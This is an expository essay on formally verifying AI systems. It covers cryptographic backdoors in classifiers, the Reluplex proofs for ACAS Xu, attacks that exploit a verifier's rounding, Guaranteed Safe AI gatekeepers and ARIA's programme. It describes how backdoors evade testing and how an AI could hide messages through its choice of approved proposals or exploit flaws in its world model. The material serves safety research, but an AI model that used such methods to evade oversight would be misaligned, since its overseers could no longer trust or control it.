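So far we have assumed that the developer wants the model to be safe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a malicious developer. For example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anybody with a secret key guarantee an application's approval by changing it very slightly. The classifier does well on ordinary applications, so the bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor.

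A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier differs from the honest one only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can do.

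Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which the bank can inspect every weight and all the training data. It covers only particular training methods for simple models, including a network with a single hidden layer. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

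Undetectable backdoors limit a certifier more than Rice's theorem does, because caution doesn't help much. If an efficient certifier, given only the finished model, approves an honest classifier as robust against small changes to its input, it will also approve the backdoored classifier, because it cannot tell them apart. To avoid that mistake, it must refuse both.

The theorem does not imply that any released model has a backdoor, and the stronger result does not cover large language models. The theorem does suggest that an outside examiner should check both the model and how the developer made it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the trainer prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers it could not choose. That proof would take considerably more work than the training, and it would help only a customer who already knew which algorithm to ask for.

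Other remedies work without finding the backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disable it if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Some further training may not be enough, since the signature-based backdoors can survive it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a later paper on removing backdoors without detecting them, by a team that again included Goldwasser.

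### From "not every system" to "no system"

Writers who think verification is impossible often mistake a limit on verifying all programs for a limit on verifying any particular program. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which proposes teaching Rice's theorem through examples such as AI alignment, concludes that guarantees of aligned behaviour "can never be total". That is true of a tool that must handle every program, but a guarantee about one program can be total, such as a proof that a simple program prints only even numbers. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. However, most programming languages are expressive enough to compute anything computable, and people use them to write predictable programs such as alarm clocks.

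*Superintelligence cannot be contained* accepts that formal verification works on restricted programs, but argues that a superintelligent machine would not be restricted, since it could run any program on any input. An operating system also runs whatever programs its users supply, yet engineers can prove that no program can read another's memory. The proof is about the barrier between the programs, so it doesn't require predicting what they will do. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) treats unverifiability as a fundamental limitation, but describes our ability to verify intelligent agents as "at best limited", which leaves room for proofs about particular systems.

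The most ambitious recent argument is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). He defines AGI as a system that can compute anything computable and rewrite itself without limit, and argues that no algorithm can certify its safety infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. He grants that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed, finite system is safe.

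Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that a certificate for an AGI would have to hold on every possible finite configuration of hardware, because the system might turn itself into any of them. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem rules out an algorithm for checking this. But a developer that releases one model with a fixed input limit needs a certificate for only one configuration. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one can take an impossibly long time. That objection is much stronger in practice, though he acknowledges that it concerns the worst case.

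Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate. This goes too far, because a system that can rewrite everything except a filter on its outputs can keep changing forever and still satisfy whatever the filter enforces. He considers such containment a loss of generality, so the disagreement is partly about what "general" means. By his definition, a language model whose weights stay fixed between versions is not an AGI, although an agent that writes and runs its own code comes closer to being one.

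His theorem does count against a certificate that covers future versions of a model without examining them. A developer that retrains its model would in general have to prove the new version safe, unless it could show that the retraining did not change the part the proof covers.

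## A proof that succeeded: the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular neural network. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University produced several such proofs for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near.

ACAS Xu takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It issues one of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Engineers first stored the answers in a lookup table, but it needed over 2 gigabytes, and they worried about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware.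 Neural networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. The engineers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

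Testers had previously run collision-avoidance systems through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that this is not enough for a neural network, because its inputs vary continuously and it could give a bad answer between any two tested points. They wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and tried to prove each one for every input it covered.

### A property written as inequalities

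One property is that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not output "clear of conflict". It covers every input that satisfies these inequalities:

- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, where ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, where θ is the intruder's direction in radians and 0 is straight ahead
- ψ ≥ 3.10, where ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's, and π (about 3.14) means that they point in opposite directions
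- v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, where these are the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second

For all such inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five. The property applies to 42 of the networks and excludes three that handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least a minute.

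This requirement is fairly modest. At those speeds the aircraft together cover 1,800 feet in under a second, which leaves too little time for a turn of three degrees per second to do much. A network could meet the requirement and still give bad advice ten seconds earlier.

### How the solver works

To prove a property, the solver looks for an input that breaks it. If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

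The difficulty comes from the hidden units, which are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights and adds them up. It passes on the total if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. If it were known in advance which units were on (passing on a positive total) and which were off, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could settle the question.

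A toy network has one input x and two units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If the first unit is on, x is positive, so the second unit is off and the output is x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, x is zero or negative and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. For x between 0.2 and 1, the solver could determine that the first unit is always on and would not need to split into cases.

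With 300 units there are 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of on and off. Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") avoids nearly all of them. It temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits into cases only when it has tried to repair the same unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which often shows whether a unit is on or off without a split. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest. For the head-on property, the solver needed about 1,200 splits per network.

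| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1500 | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 7.8 hours |
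| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The failure in the last row was a real fault. The solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network to correct it.

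The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory and so may recommend a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the specification was wrong.

### Why verification can be slow

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a computer can quickly check any proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

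The proof shows that a network can encode a famous logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A clause with inputs q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes a small piece of network that computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The value of y is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network computes "not C" as 1 − C. It then adds up the y values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A few more units force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A fast method that could verify every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

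The ACAS Xu networks were much easier to verify than the worst case, although the solver failed to answer five of the questions.

### What the proof assumes

The proofs cover only the networks' scores. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision, which would have required a model of how aircraft move. They suggested combining their method with another team's analysis, which had identified situations where collisions cannot occur with a lookup-table version of the system. The proofs also assume the sensor readings are accurate.

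The proof also assumes that rounding errors did not change the result. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each number to a limited number of digits, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

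Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a network violate a property that a verifier has certified. They used networks that classify small images, and a verifier meant to prove that no slight change to an image's pixels would alter the classification. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier only just accepted it, then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake. Finally, they added random changes of less than a millionth to the pixel values until a rounding error caused a misclassification that the verifier had ruled out. Different software and hardware round differently, so each implementation had its own set of misclassified images.

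An attacker who supplies the network has an even easier job because he can choose weights that exploit the verifier's rounding. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must account conservatively for rounding in both its own calculations and the network's, or that engineers should use networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic. The practical danger to an aircraft is probably small when one advisory scores much better than the rest, but a certifier cannot assume that one always will.

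### Verification in 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of an annual contest in which 13 tools attempted more than 3,000 problems. One set of 186 problems covers the ten ACAS Xu properties, with the first four checked on all 45 networks. Three tools solved the whole set within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the problems Reluplex had failed to solve. An engineer who retrained the networks could therefore repeat every proof in at most six hours.

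The winning tool solved about 94% of the problems in the main track. The runner-up solved almost as many. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

However, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. The organisers also had to change their rules because of rounding. In earlier years they had allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. They hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to trust the tool.

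The networks in the contest range from a few hundred weights to 138 million, but the larger ones don't come with larger versions of the ACAS Xu properties. The head-on property covers every encounter within its limits. The 138-million-weight network classifies photographs, and a proof of one of its properties would cover only small changes to the pixels of one photograph. Such a proof could establish that a slightly altered picture of a dog still gets the same label, but not what the network does with a picture of another dog.

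Katz and colleagues had tried the neighbourhood approach too. At one test point, the advisory could change if an attacker moved each input by up to 0.05, but not if the limit was 0.025. They also tried to prove that small changes would not matter at any point, but succeeded only for small networks. That proof has to compare two copies of the network over all inputs, which doubles the number of units.

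Even small neighbourhoods can be hard to verify. One set of problems in the contest uses six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. When the proposer ran the winning tool on 60,000 questions about them, it left about 5% unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. The best of the six classified 85% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60% that the classification stayed correct under brightness changes of up to 2/255.

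The contest also includes two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. They have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, in two or three layers. The proposers had to simplify the design to make verification manageable. The networks correctly classify only about 60% of the images in a standard test set.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Researchers have also tried to shorten proofs using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network does its task. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on tiny one-layer transformers that output the largest number in a list.

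If a model's task is to find the largest number in a list, one can prove how accurate it is by running it on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, that takes about 17 million runs, and each extra place in the list multiplies the total by 64. Someone who knows how the model finds the largest number can skip most of the runs by bounding what each part of the network contributes. This proof is shorter, but the minimum accuracy it guarantees is usually lower and may be well below the true accuracy.

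In these experiments, more understanding of the network allowed shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so the tightness of a bound can be used to test the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of this kind.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. The weights contain noise that the explanation doesn't cover, and a worst-case proof has to assume that the noise in every part of the network pushes towards the wrong answer at once. This makes the bound far too pessimistic, and the problem would presumably get worse with more layers. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might accept guarantees about typical cases, which could make longer proofs feasible but would be less useful against attackers, who look for the worst case.

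### What researchers have proved about language models

Proofs about language models so far concern narrow properties. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that bounds the probability of a given kind of output. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible next token, so a program can add up the probabilities of the answers it has examined. Suppose the examined answers that obey a rule add up to 90%, and those that break it add up to 2%. The true chance of a violation is then between 2% and 10%, whatever the remaining answers contain. Examining more answers narrows the range, and the bound is valid whenever the user stops.

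With the same computing budget, this verifier certified up to 7.6 times more risky prompts than a method based on random sampling. It proves properties of a language model, which many researchers had thought infeasible. But each proof covers only one prompt, and somebody must state the rule precisely enough for a program to check it.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to cover many inputs at once. It tests whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, still chooses the same next token when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. Replacing a word with a synonym probably changes the numbers by far more than that, so a certificate would not cover even a light rewording.

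The certificates also depend on a safety factor, so the method relies on testing as well as proof. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but tests found some unsound results. With a factor of 2, 150 checks on GPT-2 found no unsound results. By the rule of three, 150 independent clean checks would be consistent with an error rate of up to 2%, and these checks were not fully independent because they reused the same samples at three radii.

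The contest problem closest to language safety involves much smaller networks. One must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and another must recognise medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights sorts the lists into two categories. The proposers took each example sentence, generated reworded versions of it, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The tools then had to prove that the classifier gives the right category everywhere in the box.

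This cleverly turns meaning into inequalities, but the proof doesn't cover the model that produces the 30 numbers. A user may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box.

### The size gap and the specification gap

One gap between ACAS Xu and a general-purpose model is size. A model with a trillion weights has about 77 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and it accepts far more varied inputs. Better methods may narrow this gap, as they have since 2017, when the largest networks earlier tools could handle had only 10 to 20 hidden units. Nobody has shown that they can close it, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes the opacity of language models as a fundamental challenge for certification.

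The other gap is the missing specification, which faster solvers would not supply. The head-on property was easy to write because the inputs are physical quantities, the outputs are five scores, and engineers agree that "clear of conflict" is the wrong advice when a collision is imminent. "Gives no harmful help" has no such formal statement. Writing one would require inequalities that identify the dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and others that identify the harmful answers.

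Neighbourhood properties avoid this difficulty by assuming the network's answer to one input is correct and requiring the same answer for nearby inputs. For a chatbot, a verifier might prove that the model refuses a particular request and everything numerically close to it. But a person who rewrites the request in the past tense, or spreads it over ten messages, asks for the same thing with an input that is numerically far from the original.

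If a verifier could handle a trillion weights, developers might prove that a model never outputs a certain password, or that its answers always follow a required format, because a program can check both. They could also verify a small filter instead of the model, as some proposals suggest, but they would still need to specify what the filter should block. The ACAS Xu team had a lookup table of good answers to compare their networks with, and one of their ten properties still turned out to be wrong.

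## Guaranteed Safe AI: a proof relative to a model of the world

The solvers that verified ACAS Xu cannot handle a large language model, and nobody has written an adequate specification for one. In May 2024, seventeen researchers proposed a way to get guarantees anyway, called Guaranteed Safe AI. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; the physicist Max Tegmark; and Clark Barrett, who had worked on the ACAS Xu proofs. Under their approach, it is enough to prove that what a powerful model does has acceptable effects, without proving anything about the inside of the model.

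### World model, specification and verifier

The ACAS Xu proofs covered only a network's scores. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about an AI's effects on the world. Their approach uses a world model to predict what will happen if the AI gives a particular output, and a safety specification to define which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then shows, with evidence that others can check, how reliably the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

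Under their definition, a system is guaranteed safe if these components give it a quantitative guarantee and three conditions hold:

1. The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier's guarantee is a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable.
3. The world model covers every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and where possible it errs on the side of including too much.

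For a general-purpose model, covering every relevant effect is the hardest of these. A world model for a lift has to describe a shaft, a cab and a door, but one for a chatbot would have to include what millions of readers do with its answers.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
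|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything that humans might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

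"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the tester can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. At level 9, the true probability of failure cannot exceed the stated probability. The ACAS Xu proofs would probably rate 9 for verification, if we ignore rounding errors, but only 3 for specification. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by using an exact model of a car's sensors and a much less precise one of pedestrians.

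### A car that must ask before accelerating

Dalrymple and colleagues' fullest example is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules outrank others. Its world model is a set of driving scenarios, with descriptions of the car's parts, other road users, the road and the weather. During the drive, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with fewer rules and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

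They give no numbers, so the ones below are invented. The car is following another on a motorway, and the top rule is not to hit it. A lower rule is to keep up with traffic. The world model assumes that:

- the car in front can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, at any moment
- our car's brakes deliver at least 6 metres per second squared
- the sensor measures the gap to within a metre
- the verifier checks a new proposal every half second.

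Both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (about 108 km/h), and the sensor shows a gap of 40 metres. The AI proposes to hold this speed for the next half second. In the worst case, the car in front immediately brakes as hard as it can and stops after 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.25 metres. Our car travels 15 metres before the next check and, if it then brakes, another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres. It needs a gap of 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 metres, plus 1 metre for sensor error, which makes 34.75 metres. The measured gap is larger, so the verifier approves the proposal.

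Suppose the AI instead proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. After half a second, our car will have travelled 15.25 metres and reached 31 metres per second, and it will need another 80.1 metres to stop. With the sensor error included, the required gap is 40.1 metres, so the verifier rejects the proposal.

After any approved action, the car can still stop in time by braking at the next check. A car that starts in a safe position therefore stays safe for the whole journey, even though the verifier checks only one step ahead and then assumes that the car will brake. The verifier doesn't examine the AI, so the calculation is the same whether the proposals come from a coin toss or a network with a trillion weights.

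The guarantee depends on the world model. On ice the brakes might deliver only 3 metres per second squared, and the car would need 150 metres to stop. Or the car in front might hit a stationary lorry and stop far more abruptly than its brakes could stop it. In either case the proof would still be valid, but our car could crash. A monitor might notice the ice in time for the backup system to slow down, but it could do little about the lorry.

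An engineer could allow for the lorry by assuming that the car in front may stop instantly. Our car would then need a gap of 91 metres to hold its speed, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into that gap. A more cautious world model makes the guarantee more believable, but it also makes the product less useful.

### Why the guarantee may be a probability

Because a world model can be wrong, an honest guarantee often has to be a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose someone has proved that a plan is safe for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

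(1 − ε)^n

Our car takes 7,200 half-second steps per hour. If the world model fails at most once in a million steps, there is up to a 0.7% chance that the proof stops applying at some point in an hour. To reduce that chance to one in a billion per hour, comparable to the target for airliners, the world model must fail less than once in 7.2 trillion steps. By the rule of three, confirming this on the road would take three billion hours of driving without a world model failure, which is as long as testing the car directly would take.

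With this proof, engineers therefore have to test the world model instead of the AI. This is still progress, because they can test brakes on a rig, and the results remain valid when the developer retrains the AI. An error in the world model also would not necessarily cause a crash.

Economists call uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on Knightian uncertainty. The car's world model handles it by assigning no probability to the leader braking, so the verifier must show safety for every braking force up to the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, as a set of possibilities that the verifier must cover in full.

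The formula also has a weakness that matters more as the AI gets better at planning. An AI that searches through millions of plans for the one that scores best may pick a plan precisely because the world model overrates it. Ordinary drivers do not seek out the world model's errors in this way, so an ε that engineers measured on ordinary driving could be much too low. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with specifications, where a stand-in for "harm" may work well until a powerful system starts optimising against it.

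### The gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, calls the checking component a gatekeeper. The powerful AI cannot act on the world directly. It sends proposals to the gatekeeper, which carries out only those proved to meet the specification. In ARIA's original plan, the gatekeeper would itself be an AI system that understood and reduced the risks of other AI agents.

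An AI can serve as a gatekeeper without being trusted, because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The AI can search for the proof, and a checker of a few hundred lines, written by people, can confirm it. People then need to trust only the checker, the world model, the specification and the hardware that runs them.

This design avoids several of the problems that defeat attempts to prove a whole model safe. The gatekeeper checks the model's outputs, so it does not need to consider the 10^500 possible prompts. It blocks any action that lacks a proof, even if the model recognises tests or hides a backdoor. A developer can also replace the model without redoing the work, provided the new version is not much better at finding flaws in the world model.

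Under this design, the developer would prove before release that no unapproved action can get past the gatekeeper. Most of the proofs about actions would come during use, when the system has information about its situation. The pre-release proof would resemble the proofs that an operating system keeps programs apart. A regulator could check it without trusting the developer, but would need some way to confirm that it applied to the system being run.

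The gatekeeper protects only against actions that go through it. Anyone who steals the model's weights, or downloads them if they are open, can run the model without the gatekeeper. An AI could also send hidden messages through its choice of proposals. If 1,024 delivery routes all meet the specification, picking one conveys ten bits of information, and a thousand such choices could convey about 200 words. Supporters suggest requiring a second proof that the approved answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. They also suggest a less strict version that limits how many acceptable answers the AI may choose from.

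Blocking an action is not always safe either. A car's controller cannot safely switch off at 108 km/h, so Dalrymple and colleagues require a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

### Hardware that demands proofs, and Scientist AI

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, both co-authors of the 2024 proposal, had made stronger claims in 2023, arguing that mathematical proof was the only route to controllable artificial general intelligence. Under their plan, chips, DNA synthesisers and drones would not run any AI program that lacked a proof of compliance. This would also cover open-weight models, since a downloaded model would run only on hardware that enforced the rules.

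The plan starts from simple devices, such as sensors and memory chips, and combines them into larger systems whose proofs build on the proofs of the parts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the hardware matters because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. The devices would erase their secret keys if they detected tampering.

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that even a superintelligent machine cannot do what is mathematically impossible, but a proof shows only that an action is impossible within the world model. A superintelligent machine would be unusually good at finding where that model is wrong. The plan would also need every chip factory to cooperate, and some way to deal with the chips people already own. Parts of it look much more practical, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser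 that cannot make certain listed pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a given place or for a limited time.

Bengio gives up some rigour to cover more kinds of question. He proposes a system called Scientist AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability were too high. The estimate comes from many theories at once, each weighted by how well it explains the data:

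P(harm) = sum over all theories of P(theory given the data) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose theories with 99% of the weight predict that a new chemical is harmless, and a theory with the remaining 1% predicts that it will kill whoever handles it. The estimated risk of death from handling it is 1%, so a guardrail with a limit of one in a million would block that action. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

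Nobody can do this calculation exactly for realistic problems, because there are too many theories. A neural network can approximate it, and in principle the approximation gets closer to the right answer with more training. But when training stops, the user may not know how far off the estimate is, and if the network has missed the theory that matters, the guardrail will give that theory no weight. Dalrymple and colleagues put this kind of inference at level 6 for verifiers, below the level 8 that they say strong guarantees need, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI still accepts it.

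### What ARIA has built

ARIA has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan in February 2024, and ARIA (2024) opened the first call for proposals with £3.5 million. One part of the programme would produce a language for writing world models and specifications, and tools to check proofs. Another would use machine learning to help experts build the models. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA wanted guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation, and hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

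The plan has since changed considerably. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do the machine learning, but cancelled that part in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought most of the abilities the programme needed would appear without a dedicated team. ARIA moved the money to the tools.

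ARIA then dropped a planned call for physical applications. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, the call was meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than letting people chat with a general-purpose model. That aim relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which ARIA says the pace of progress has disproved.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new plan dated May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In 2024 the proofs were supposed to become a condition for deploying powerful AI, but the programme now uses AI to write proofs that protect other systems, partly against AI that companies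 have released without any proof.

There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. In HACMS, an earlier American military programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The work was slow and expensive, and Ammann hopes that AI will make it cheap. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

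The programme's results so far are mostly preparatory, and none is yet a gatekeeper that keeps a powerful AI within proven limits in the physical world. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the new languages, and at least seven of their projects had closed by September 2026. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models and picked out promising uses.

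In September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for security software with machine-checked proofs. In the November version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate red team attacks each system. Even when software is verified, an attack can reveal a false assumption that the proof relied on. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

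### Software that AI writes and proves

Software suits this approach because its world model can be small. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is translating a program from C to Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. An AI writes the translation and the proof, and nobody needs to trust the AI.

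Companies have started to sell tools of this kind. Harmonic said in October 2026 that its Aristotle system could verify C programs and chip designs (Soni, *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*). The American fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle took four hours to recreate some of the software that controls its reactor, given a research paper and a 254-word prompt. A proof about such software would not show that the reactor was safe, since 254 words are too few to describe much of how a reactor may fail.

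A company Barrett co-founded in the same field has raised $70 million, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that Sequent, a smaller London start-up, has raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

As AI takes over the proofs, mistakes in the specification matter more. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. People can spot this omission, but they might miss one in a thousand-page specification, especially if an AI wrote that too. Ammann expects human effort to concentrate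 on auditing specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme funds tools that search for surprising cases to show auditors.

### Can anyone model a virus or a reader?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI accept that proofs about software work, but doubt that anyone can extend them to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check part of its landing computer. The check covered the design for every permitted input but not the parachute or a faulty transistor, and most of the risk in a Mars landing lies outside the software. Critics also point out that no carmaker has a proof that a self-driving car will not crash, despite strong commercial reasons to want one.

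Supporters answer that the world model can be true without being precise. To show that a machine will not overheat, an engineer needs to know only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, not its exact value. Likewise, in the motorway example, nobody has to predict when the car in front will brake.

Biology is a more difficult case. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that decides whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture by showing that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Critics reply that predicting what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

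Supporters reply that the full simulation is unnecessary. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires a model of a patch of cell membrane about 200 nanometres across. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but supporters consider that acceptable as a starting point. They admit that the full plan is beyond current technology.

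This is a reasonable answer for viruses, and it makes the problem much smaller, but it leaves out toxins, bacteria that do harm without entering cells, and DNA inserted into human cells by other means. A customer might also order harmless-looking pieces from several companies and join them together, much like the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues describe. A synthesiser that refuses to make anything on a fixed list of known pathogens is far easier to specify, but it would miss new pathogens.

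Critics also worry about the data that go into the model. Even with perfect laws of biology, a gatekeeper would still need data on which diseases a particular patient has. A margin for error covers accidental errors, as it did with the car's sensor, but an attacker can feed the system readings that are wrong by far more than any reasonable margin. Tamper-proof sensors would help, but a camera that works correctly can still film a fake scene.

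Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. The first is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it lets other people challenge the assumptions, but writing an assumption down does not make it more accurate. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But an AI might do great damage by exploiting one software bug it understands very well, without understanding much else. And a model inside an AI's network is of little use for a proof if people cannot read it.

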